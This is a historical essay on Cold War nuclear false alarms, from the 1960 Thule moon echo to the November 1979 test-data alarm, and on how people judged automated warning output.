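# Cold War nuclear false alarms and human error in automated decision systems

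## How missile warning worked and where people decided

From about 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union built networks of radars, and later satellites, to detect a nuclear missile attack before the first warhead landed. Computers combined the sensor reports and displayed the result to officers, who had minutes to judge whether an attack had begun. Several times between 1960 and 1983, they faced a false alarm, meaning any warning of attack when no attack is under way. Echoes from the moon, simulated test data, a failed chip and sunlight on clouds caused false alarms, and people rejected each one before anyone fired a weapon. In two other episodes, crews of automated air-defense systems misidentified aircraft and shot them down, killing people aboard an Iranian airliner in 1988 and friendly aircraft in 2003.

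Historians have studied the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War, and safety researchers have used them as examples of how complex organizations fail. Interest has revived because armed forces are adopting machine learning for decision-support tools, which gather, filter or score information or recommend actions, but leave the decision to a person. The American warning system of around 1980 was a very large tool of this kind. Researchers can follow a warning through it step by step using declassified records and two official inquiries.

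### From the sensor to the command post

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater examined the missile warning system for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), divided the system into sensors, computers with their communication lines, and command posts.

Satellites were the first to detect a launch. They registered the infrared light from a burning rocket motor shortly after launch and matched it against the signatures of earlier Soviet missiles. Next, the PAVE PAWS radars on the east and west coasts would pick up submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) within minutes, and two older radars in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico. Land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) would come into view of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) radars in Greenland, Alaska and England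 several minutes later. A radar in North Dakota called PARCS would follow the ICBMs on the last part of their flight. Even this level involved human judgment, since a PAVE PAWS operator sent a statement of confidence in the report along with the data, as Lieutenant Colonel Richard Cammarota explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985).

The reports went to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that assessed missile warnings at Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), describes the three segments of NORAD's computer system, the 427M. The communications segment received messages from the sensors and formatted and routed outgoing messages. GAO called it the most critical element of the system because it controlled all communications. The second segment processed and displayed missile warnings.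 The third tracked man-made objects in orbit, including those about to fall back to Earth, which can look like missiles on radar.

NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts. One belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The others were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its alternate at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. The satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars also sent data directly to all three posts. A duty officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's analysis of a submarine attack with the sensor data. BMEWS and the remaining radars sent data only to NORAD, so the other posts had to rely on NORAD's analysis of it.

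### Two kinds of evidence and very little time

The main cross-check was dual phenomenology, the rule that an attack must show up through two different physical effects, such as infrared light from a rocket motor and a radar echo from a solid object, before anyone believes it. Sunlight or a fire on the ground may look like a rocket plume to an infrared detector, but neither produces an object that radar can track.

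An example with invented figures shows the advantage. If the satellites and the radars each gave a false indication of attack in one hour out of every thousand, either network alone would raise a false alarm about every six weeks. If their errors were independent, both would do so in the same hour only once in a million hours, or roughly once in 114 years. The gain depends entirely on that independence. If one faulty computer handles both streams, it can put false satellite detections and false radar tracks on a screen together, and the second kind of evidence then adds nothing to the first. The direct feeds to the command posts guarded against this to some extent, since they bypassed NORAD's processing.

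Cammarota wrote that no significant action normally followed a satellite warning until another source had confirmed it, "except in cases of early, substantial single-source evidence". He did not say how much evidence counted as substantial, and a large false alarm might qualify.

Waiting for the BMEWS radars to confirm a launch used up about half of an ICBM's flight time, which was about 30 minutes. Satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and BMEWS about 15, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The same account cites a memoir by Robert Gates, later defense secretary, which puts the president's share of that time at three to seven minutes.

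Missiles launched from submarines close to the coast left less time for warning and decisions. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report an SLBM launch off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as saying that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". A radar at Mount Hebo had picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. In a real attack, the first warheads might have hit the warning system itself. Hart and Goldwater observed that SLBMs could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so commanders could count on the full system for only a short time.

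### Three conferences

When data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four command posts joined a conference call. There were three levels of call, and each higher level brought in more senior people. The counts, from Hart and Goldwater, cover January 1979 to June 1980.

| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | Number held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference | Duty officers at the four command posts | To evaluate the data until NORAD's commander judged whether a threat existed | 3,703 routine; 147 on possible threats to North America |
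| Threat assessment conference | More senior officers as well, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | To determine the nature of the threat and direct first steps to protect the forces | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | All senior personnel, including the president | To deal with a threat that persisted | 0 |

Duty officers thus held about seven missile display conferences a day and considered a possible threat to the continent about twice a week. Routine conferences rose from 1,544 in all of 1979 to 2,159 in the first half of 1980, nearly three times the daily rate. Hart and Goldwater did not explain the increase. Some conferences followed only a change in a sensor's position or configuration, while others concerned real rockets. Odom (1978), in *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit*, told Brzezinski that the satellites recorded launches almost every day, including American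 and Soviet ones. He considered this an advantage because it gave the operators long experience of how the satellites behaved.

Rejecting alarms was therefore a routine part of the operators' work. They could not have avoided it by making the sensors less sensitive, because a sensor that filters out every doubtful signal will eventually miss a missile. Hart and Goldwater called the balance between false alarms and missed missiles "a continuing problem".

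All 3,703 routine conferences, however, began with a physical signal or a reconfigured sensor. NORAD spokesmen guessed that failing computers or communication lines produced false data two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of these events before June 1980. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, a 2023 reconstruction from declassified documents, notes that it is unclear who classed them as random failures, or how. The officers had a great deal of practice with odd infrared signals but very little with a screen full of missiles that no sensor had detected. Such displays led to two of the four threat assessment conferences, those of November 1979 and June 1980.

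The other two were caused by real objects. One was the rocket body of October 1979. The other began on the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time, when Soviet forces fired missiles from the Kuril Islands for troop training. From early tracking data, a computer can predict only a range of possible impact points, known as a threat fan. One missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. He thought the duty officers might have avoided the conference but had been prudent to call it.

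GAO lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. But the White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, states that officers contained the alarm before it reached that level, so Hart and Goldwater's figure of four is the better one.

Odom's times for the March episode also show how early the forces reacted. SAC changed its readiness at 21:30, two minutes before the threat assessment conference began, and the president's emergency command aircraft started to roll at 21:32. SAC followed its own procedure alongside the conferences. Until June 1980, its duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker force at any indication of missile attack. Crews would run to their aircraft and start the engines, because bombers on the ground had only a few minutes to escape. The officer had almost no discretion over this first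 step, which was also the easiest to undo. Hart and Goldwater defended the arrangement as prudent and stressed that an attack would require many further steps, all controlled by senior civilian and military leaders.

### What a false alarm could set off

How much harm a believed false alarm could do depended on whether a country planned to fire before or after the first explosion. Launch on warning means firing missiles on the evidence of sensors, before any enemy warhead has exploded. Countries consider it because missiles in silos, and perhaps the leaders with authority to fire them, may not survive an attack. The alternative is to wait for detonations and retaliate with whatever survives. A country that waits can tell an alarm was false when half an hour passes and nothing explodes. Launch on warning requires leaders to decide before then, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

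American policy on launch on warning was ambiguous. Odom noted in January 1978 that Defense Secretary Harold Brown seemed extremely reluctant to announce such a policy, or even to give the impression that the United States had one. Yet in the late 1970s planners added the option, which the Pentagon called "launch under attack", to the war plans. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, believed this weakened an older safeguard that required confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* treats the option as a continuing danger. A commentary on the defense website Warrior Maven replies that the United States does not rely on it and has built its forces to ride out an attack. Both can be true, because even if nobody intends to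 use the option, a president who has it must still decide in a few minutes whether to use it.

Precautions short of launch are also risky, because the other side may observe them. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state does something it did not intend, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts deliberately but unknowingly crosses an adversary's red line. Bomber crews who start their engines on a false alarm could cause inadvertent escalation.

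The Soviet chain was similar. A duty officer at the satellite control center reported to the headquarters of the warning system, which reported to the General Staff. The General Staff would then consult the country's leader, who in 1983 was Yuri Andropov, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. During the 1980s the Soviet Union also developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating if an American strike killed the leadership. If contact with the leaders had ceased and nuclear weapons were detonating, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would transmit firing orders to the ICBMs. In principle such a system lets leaders wait before responding to a warning, since retaliation no longer depends on their survival, but it also leaves far fewer people to notice a mistake.

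### Where errors enter

A false warning can start with a sensor correctly detecting an object that isn't a missile, as when the Mount Hebo radar tracked a piece of space debris. It can also come from a computer error even when the sensor data are sound. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) told Brzezinski that a computer mistake in the PARCS system had led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference on 21 June 1978, the third such conference that year. He added that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start because PARCS came near the end of the warning sequence, so satellites, and probably other radars, would already have detected real missiles.

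A correct result can still be corrupted in the display or in the message that carries it to another command post, as happened in June 1980. People also introduce errors. During one test of the 427M system, an operator at Buckley, in Colorado, mistakenly ordered a satellite ground station in Australia to set a switch, and the station transmitted test data as real. According to a declassified memorandum at the National Security Archive, the test team recognized the mistake and the matter went no further than a missile display conference.

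People also judge the machines' output at the end of the chain, where they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, or the absence of an alarm, over other available evidence. Horowitz and colleagues describe it as users "surrendering their judgment to the system", and they expect the danger to be greater when users cannot see how the system reached its result. An officer who ignores a telephone report of a launch because the screen is blank shows the same bias as one who believes a false alarm despite contrary evidence. Dismissing a true warning after thousands of false ones is a different error, caused by too little trust in the machine. Training officers to resist one of these errors may make them more prone to the other.

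Writers often call these events near misses, meaning that they could have led to disaster but did not. How close they came is often disputed. After the alarms of June 1980, Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war, while GAO held that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". The two judgments are compatible, since a crisis is much less than a war. Geoffrey Forden goes further in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, where he maintains that American and Russian missile forces have each come close to launching on two occasions.

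Only a few of the thousands of false warnings are documented well enough to reconstruct in detail how people dealt with them. The cases here meet two conditions. A machine's output reached people who had to judge it, and enough of the record survives to establish what they saw and did. The first condition excludes accidents such as the Air Force's mistaken transfer of nuclear-tipped cruise missiles between two bases in 2007, which involved no warning system. The second excludes most of the lesser conferences, for which little more than a short memorandum is public. It also favors American alarms that led to an official inquiry, so the cases cannot be used to calculate a rate of failure. The errors that people caught cannot show by themselves why people judged correctly, so two cases in which people judged wrongly are included for comparison.

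## False warnings from new systems in 1960 and 1962

The earliest of these alarms came on 5 October 1960 from the BMEWS radar at Thule, in northwest Greenland. The site had been in service for less than a week when its radar picked up the rising moon and its computers signaled a missile attack at the highest alarm level. Two years later, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US military put radars and airfields to new uses at a few days' notice, and more false alarms followed.

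### How a radar can mistake the moon for a missile

The Air Force built Thule in a hurry and with less equipment than it wanted. It had shelved a plan for such radars in 1955 because of the cost, then revived it within weeks of the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, Ray's study for the Air Force's Air Defense Command, reports that the Air Force opened Thule with four search radars and no tracking radar to stay under a spending limit. The tracking radars were meant partly to reduce false alarms. Builders started on Thule's first tracker in October 1960, the month of the moon alarm, and finished it the following July.

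Each search radar sent out two flat, fan-shaped beams, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7. A missile rising from Soviet territory would cross the lower beam and then the upper one. A computer could use these crossings to estimate the missile's path and predict its landing point to within about 300 miles.

To find how far away an object is, a radar sends out a short pulse of radio waves and times the echo. The waves travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second, and cover the distance twice, so:

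range = (speed of light × delay) ÷ 2

An echo from a missile 3,000 kilometers away returns after 0.02 seconds. This timing gives the correct distance only if the receiver matches each echo to the pulse that caused it. A simple radar measures from the latest pulse, which is correct as long as every echo arrives before the next pulse leaves. At 27 pulses per second, a published rate for the type of radar at Thule, the gap between pulses is 0.037 seconds. Such a radar can therefore measure ranges up to about 5,550 kilometers without confusing one pulse's echo with another's, which is enough for missiles over the Arctic.

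The moon is about 384,400 kilometers away, and its echo takes 2.56 seconds to return. The radar sends 69 more pulses in that time, and the echo arrives about 0.009 seconds after the last one. Measured from that pulse, the moon appears to be about 1,300 kilometers away. This false range varies with the moon's actual distance, but it always falls within the distances the computer checks for missiles.

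Engineers already understood this limit. The U.S. Army Signal Corps' *Investigation Pertaining to Elimination of Ambiguities Due to High Pulse Repetition Rates* (1953–1956) looked for ways around it. The Air Force's 1957 requirement also asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. But few earlier radars had been powerful enough for echoes from the moon to be a problem. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) treats the episode as a problem that nobody had considered during the design and that was discovered only when the system was in use.

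### Why officers rejected the alarm

At NORAD's operations center in Colorado Springs, the display showed alarm level five, the highest at the time. According to Ray, the system first reported objects in the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, in the upper fan. NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the system never predicted any impact points. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a once-secret Institute for Defense Analyses history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, also reports that there were no predicted impact points and adds that SAC treated the alarm as false too. Neither history mentions any movement of forces.

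The missing impact point was strong evidence that the track was not a missile, because the computer's main task with a real missile track was to predict where the missile would land. The 20-minute interval was another clue, although Ray does not say whether anyone used it at the time. Planners expected a missile's whole flight to last 33 to 46 minutes, so it could hardly have spent 20 minutes climbing from one fan to the other.

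Stone and Banner's history of work at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, gives more of the credit to people at Thule. In their account, the command center had to confirm the warning by telephone with the radar site before anyone could send alerts to the president or the bombers. An Air Force captain at the site suspected a malfunction and asked for time to check. He switched off the transmitter in the sector producing the alarms, and when the echoes stopped, he correctly inferred that they came from the moon.

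The test as described would have ruled out a fault inside the receiver, but it could not have shown whether the echoes came from missiles, because echoes from real missiles would stop too. The captain could have identified the moon only by noticing that the echoes continued for about two and a half seconds after the transmitter went off, which Stone and Banner do not mention. They also date the alarm to 6 September, before the site had entered service. Both official histories give 5 October, which is more likely.

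Wright reports that the radar signaled an attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". He gives no source for this figure, and neither official history contains it. If the computer did display such a number, it could have measured only how well the echoes matched the programmers' definition of a threat. The program had no category for the moon, so the number could not have accounted for the possibility that the echoes came from it.

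### Record and legend

Later accounts differ over how alarmed people were. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on runways until Brainerd Holmes, an engineer from the contractor RCA, worked out the cause over the telephone from his home. The Danish chronology *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, from Det danske Fredsakademi, quotes a book in which crews fuel missiles and an officer recalls that "fingers were definitely placed on buttons". The same passage mistakenly calls the Thule radar White Alice, which was a communications network in Alaska.

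Other details conflict with the construction records. According to Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, one reason for doubt was that the BMEWS sites at Clear, Alaska, and Fylingdales, England, could not confirm the attack. But neither site was working yet. Clear began operating in September 1961 and Fylingdales two years later. *BMEWS* (McManus, 1996), a memoir by a former Thule technician, describes the doors of Cheyenne Mountain being closed for several hours, but NORAD had not yet moved there and was using a windowless building at Ent Air Force Base. McManus is more useful on the technical side, recalling that the angles, speeds and frequency shifts of the echoes did not match a real threat, and that the number of echoes overwhelmed the computer.

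Even the size of the apparent attack is uncertain. *4-Minute Nightmare*, a press report from little more than a year later, mentions a signal that one ICBM was on its way. Time's *Television Actuals*, a review of a televised re-creation, describes more than a hundred objects crossing the pole, and McManus writes of thousands of warnings. These accounts may differ partly because they count different things, since a single object can produce many warnings.

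The best-known story is harder to judge. Air Marshal Roy Slemon, a Canadian in charge of NORAD that day, is said to have asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was, and to have concluded that an attack was very unlikely when he heard that Khrushchev was in New York. Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961), a Hungarian-American newspaper, printed the story within about a year, so it is not a late invention, and Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting. However, the official histories do not mention the story. If Slemon did ask, he was using evidence from outside the warning system, which a fault in the radar or computer could not have corrupted.

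On the whole, the official version deserves more trust. It was written for readers with security clearances, so there was less reason to calm the public than in a press statement. However, it may rely on the same Air Force files, and a short official summary can easily leave out how frightened people were. The record supports at most a few tense minutes at NORAD and Thule, and contains no sign of preparations to retaliate.

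### The repair, and the next false alarms

The permanent repair relied on the moon being much farther away than any missile. RCA first proposed a software test that removed most of the moon echoes. A member of a Lincoln Laboratory team that went to Thule in December 1960 then realized that changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds would remove all of them. The receiver would be on a different frequency by the time an echo returned from the moon, but it would still pick up an echo from a missile, which would return within a few hundredths of a second. The team presented the idea to NORAD's commander on 20 January 1961, more than three months after the alarm. McManus, who credits RCA's engineers with the device, remembers that operators called it the "Moon Gater" and switched it on when they expected the moon to rise in a sector. It also left the receivers slightly out of tune,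 so warning lights in the control room routinely turned yellow.

New sources of error soon appeared. Passing vehicles and test equipment at the site caused electrical interference, but it showed up in only one fan and caused little concern. Satellites and their fragments were more troublesome because they crossed both fans, as a missile would. Engineers corrected this problem at Thule and Clear in July 1961. Each of these repairs addressed a source of error that had already caused false alarms, and none helped with a different radar elsewhere.

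### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for about two weeks the two countries were close to war. On 22 October, American forces went to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness. Two days later, SAC went to DEFCON 2, one step below war. A false alarm was now more dangerous because more weapons were ready for use and an attack was easier to believe.

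The public knew almost nothing about the false alarms of that month until Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, reconstructed several of them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which tests rival theories of accidents against the nuclear record. Most later versions rely on his account. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war*, for example, uses Sagan's version wherever its sources disagree. Matching accounts on the internet therefore often repeat his, and their details are only as reliable as the military records and interviews he used.

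#### The wrong alarm at Volk Field

According to Sagan, a guard at an air-defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence around midnight on 25 October. He fired at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which was linked to alarms at other bases in the region. Someone had wired the system incorrectly at Volk Field, in Wisconsin, so the klaxon ordering interceptors to take off sounded there instead of the sabotage warning.

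The intruder was a bear. The interceptors were F-106A fighters armed with nuclear weapons for use against Soviet bombers. Their pilots knew that commanders had ruled out practice alerts during DEFCON 3, so they assumed that war had begun. The aircraft were starting to move down the runway when officers at Volk Field contacted Duluth and learned of the mistake. One officer drove a car onto the runway and signaled to the pilots to stop.

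The fault in this case was in an electrical connection, not a computer's judgment. But the pilots were still responding to an automatic signal, and a klaxon gave them less to examine than a radar display gave NORAD. They could not look for missing impact points or ask how confident the system was. The ban on practice alerts was meant to prevent confusion, but it made this worse by removing the most likely innocent explanation. At a lower level of alert, a pilot could have supposed the klaxon was a drill.

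Interceptors could not have attacked the Soviet Union, so the more immediate danger was that their pilots, believing they were at war, would meet American bombers in the dark. SAC was keeping many bombers airborne to protect them from a surprise attack, and this practice also caused accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* notes that in the years of airborne alert, aircraft carrying nuclear weapons crashed and crews dropped bombs by mistake.

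#### A missile for Tampa

The missiles in Cuba also exposed a gap in the warning network. BMEWS faced north across the Arctic, so missiles from Cuba would have passed behind it. The Air Force filled the gap with available equipment in an operation called Falling Leaves. On 24 October, it switched an RCA radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, from tracking satellites to watching Cuba, with direct lines to NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. According to *The Role of the Morristown* (2012), a blog post based on Sagan's book, Sagan called the arrangement a "quick fix".

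The Moorestown operators first had trouble with an American ballistic missile, which the military test-fired from Florida during the crisis and the crew nearly reported as an attack. Commanders then postponed further test launches. The tests had continued because nobody had considered how they would look on a radar that was now watching for missiles from the same direction. Sagan found a similar lapse at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where an Atlas ICBM was ready for a test flight when the alert began. The Air Force launched it anyway while crews nearby were fitting other missiles with nuclear warheads, and a Soviet observer might have mistaken the launch for an attack.

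On the morning of 28 October, shortly before Moscow announced that it would withdraw its missiles, radar operators at Moorestown reported a missile launch from Cuba. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa* gives the predicted time of impact as 9:02. The operators had been running a tape that simulated a missile attack when a satellite came into view, and they mistook the combination of the simulated launch and the satellite's radar echo for a real attack.

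NORAD passed the warning to SAC. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018), which summarizes Sagan's findings, the warning lost credibility a few minutes after the predicted impact, when nobody had detected an explosion in Florida. SAC had not launched anything in response. Moorestown then explained what had happened.

Two safeguards should have caught the mistake earlier. Other radars were supposed to cover the same area, but they were not working. The operators, whose radar had been tracking satellites a few days earlier, should also have received notice that a satellite was about to pass overhead. They received none because, according to Sagan, the unit that normally supplied it had been given other work during the crisis. The same hurried reorganization had left both the other radars and the satellite notices unavailable.

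The coincidence of tape and satellite is plausible, although it can sound too neat and the account rests on Sagan's reading of the records. Crews on unfamiliar equipment have good reason to run practice tapes, and by 1962 satellites were passing overhead regularly. The more often both happened, the more likely they were to coincide. Simulated data played a larger part in the November 1979 alarm, when it appeared on the screens of four command posts at once.

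That same afternoon, according to Sagan, the crew of a radar that had just begun operating at Laredo, Texas, mistook a satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD's staff thought the report came from Moorestown, which they considered more reliable. This alarm also ended when no impact followed.

The officers who dealt with Moorestown had much less time than those who dealt with Thule. BMEWS allowed a quarter of an hour, enough for a telephone call and an experiment with the transmitter, but a missile from Cuba could reach Florida in a few minutes. Even the coastal radars later built to detect submarine missiles gave only three to seven minutes, according to Wainstein and colleagues. With so little time and no second radar, the surest test left was to wait and see whether Tampa was hit. A policy of launch on warning would have ruled out waiting.

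### The submarine B-59

Isolation can mislead people even when no sensor or computer is faulty. On 27 October, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 near the quarantine line around Cuba and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but the submarine's officers apparently never heard of it. The submarine was hot, its batteries were running low, and it had lost contact with Moscow. The Americans did not know that it carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead.

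The main witness, a communications intelligence officer named Vadim Orlov, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that war might already have started and ordered the torpedo made ready. By Orlov's account, Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Vasily Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov did not describe a formal vote. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) repeats the popular version, in which three officers voted on whether to fire the torpedo and Arkhipov prevented it by voting no.

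Other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky gave the order. Arkhipov said in 1997 that the dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired their guns. He said a captain who dived at once could have believed that he was under attack. These accounts were given from memory decades later, and they cannot all be right about when the danger was greatest. They are good evidence that Savitsky could have mistaken harassment for war, but weaker evidence that one man's veto prevented a war.

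## Simulated attack data on live screens, 9 November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, the displays at all four American command posts showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The data came from a test scenario that had entered NORAD's live computers. In 1962, a practice tape had misled the crew of a single radar at Moorestown, but by 1979 the military had networked its warning computers, so simulated data could reach every command post at once. NORAD's system also sent the warning automatically to command centers in Canada and Britain.

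### Six minutes of alarm

Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the alarm in a top-secret report to President Carter. Odom (1979) passed the report to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. According to Brown, NORAD operators could not tell at once that the display was false and rightly began the procedures for a mass raid. At the Pentagon, the deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference, which did not include the president.

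Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that the data from their direct sensor feeds could not have come from a real attack. The infrared satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had found no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. Officers at NORAD began to notice similar contradictions after about a minute. The conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

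The officers needed to confirm that the sensors were working and had detected no missiles, since a broken radar would also detect none. Once they had confirmed both, an error in NORAD's processing or display became much more likely than an attack that every sensor had missed.

A later posting by the National Security Archive gives a total of 1,400 missiles, which is compatible with Brown's figure because he counted only submarine-launched missiles. The posting also states that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", but that wording contradicts the other records and is probably a slip.

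In those few minutes, ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president or Brown aboard. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), a briefing for NATO allies, adds that commanders recalled the fighters within minutes and that none carried nuclear weapons. It attributes their takeoff to an earlier alert, but Sagan found that there had been no such alert.

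Accounts disagree about how the nuclear forces responded. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes bomber crews boarding their aircraft and missile crews going to their highest alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered higher readiness for any nuclear force. The State Department told the allies much the same, but Pentagon officials had cleared its text, so that statement is not independent confirmation.

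Brown's version is the better evidence, since he was writing secretly to a president who could check it. But he was also defending his own department, and his account is hard to reconcile with SAC's standing instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Either the direct sensor data persuaded SAC's duty officer almost immediately not to alert the bombers, or Brown left out some precautions. SAC crews did start their engines in June 1980, and later writers may have merged the two alarms.

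### The story of the wrong tape

Software that simulated a Soviet attack was being used to test the 427M computers when it was "inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the "precise mode of failure could not be replicated". Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that someone at NORAD had loaded an exercise tape into the live system by mistake. Most popular accounts still repeat this version, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

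The test tape existed, and the State Department told the allies that part of its recorded scenario had gone out to other commands. The records contain no finding that an operator picked up the wrong recording. In March 1980, General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that he did not know whether the cause had been human error, computer error or both, but that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition.

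The White House was dissatisfied with the explanation too. According to the State Department's *National Security Policy*, a collection of declassified papers, Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called it an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and wanted Brown to say explicitly what had happened. Carter wrote on Brown's report, "This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately."

The cause matters because each explanation calls for a different fix. If an operator loaded the wrong tape, NORAD could label its tapes better and train its staff. But careful operators would not be enough if test data could reach the live display by a route that nobody could reproduce, and NORAD would then have to run its tests on other computers.

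### Why NORAD tested on live computers

Senator Hart visited NORAD after the alarm and asked why it had allowed development tests on the 427M. His briefers replied that NORAD had recognized the danger and recommended a separate computer for testing, but that the request had been refused for "lack of funds". NORAD had good reason to shift some of the blame elsewhere, but its account fits the troubled history of the 427M.

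The Air Force had begun the upgrade in 1968, hoping to have it running by 1976. In 1981, GAO reported that it would not be running until November of that year. The system had grown to 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, and the Air Force's inspector general put the cost overrun at $80 million to $100 million.

One cause of the delay was that the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had directed NORAD in 1970 to use the standard computers and software of the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, a network that linked American headquarters around the world. The computers were not designed to process messages in real time, as they arrived, so programmers had to write complicated additional software to make them respond quickly enough. This work cost NORAD nearly $3 million a year, about a quarter of its software resources.

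Even then the computers lacked capacity. By 1978, NORAD had postponed 49 missile-warning requirements without setting a new date. It was also tracking most of the 4,000 or more objects in orbit with less accurate methods than it had planned.

Divided management made matters worse. Eight contractors worked on the system under four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. The program office was in Massachusetts, and NORAD's commander asked three times for it to move to Colorado. The office's managers moved in 1975, but control of the contracts stayed behind. Two years later, an independent review group found the management severely fragmented and recommended a single contracting manager. The Air Force's Electronic Systems Division, which ran the program office, rejected the idea. NORAD also signed a contract with Ford Aerospace that largely duplicated one the division already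 had with the company. NORAD took over the last of the contracts only in September 1979, two months before the alarm.

GAO's schedule shows where the time went:

| Stage | Typical upgrade | 427M |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and purchase | 34 months | 34 months |
| Preparing the site and installing equipment | 12 months | 26 months |
| Converting the software | 12 months | 69 months |
| Completing the tests | 6 months | 26 months |
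| Total | 64 months | 155 months |

The final stage of testing began around September 1979, counting back from November 1981. The alarm therefore came early in a long period of tests on computers that officers were already using to watch for missiles.

GAO attributed the false alarms to faulty procedures and inadequate software checks. It did not hold the contractors responsible, and it found no connection between the failures and the legal process for buying computers. The management problems contributed less directly. They left NORAD without a separate computer for tests, and with unfinished software and overloaded machines years after the work should have ended.

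### The telephone call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about this alarm may describe a different false alarm. In his memoir, Robert Gates, who had worked on the National Security Council staff, recounts what Brzezinski told him. Odom woke Brzezinski with a call at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked him to confirm the launch and the targets, and to make sure SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to say there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before he meant to telephone the president, Odom called a third time and said other warning systems had reported no launches.

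Gates attributes the alarm to exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, and the National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November. UPI (2019) moves the whole alarm to three in the morning, which makes the story consistent. But Sagan's reconstruction puts the November alarm in mid-morning, when Odom is unlikely to have found Brzezinski asleep. The pace doesn't fit the story either, because officers noticed contradictions within a minute and settled the matter in less than six minutes, which leaves little time for three calls with pauses between them.

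Other writers, including Kimball (2019), date the call to Brzezinski to 3 June 1980. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) opens with almost the same words as Kimball but puts the call in November. According to WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*, Brzezinski told an interviewer in 2013 that the call came on 19 November 1979, but GAO lists no threat assessment conference on that date.

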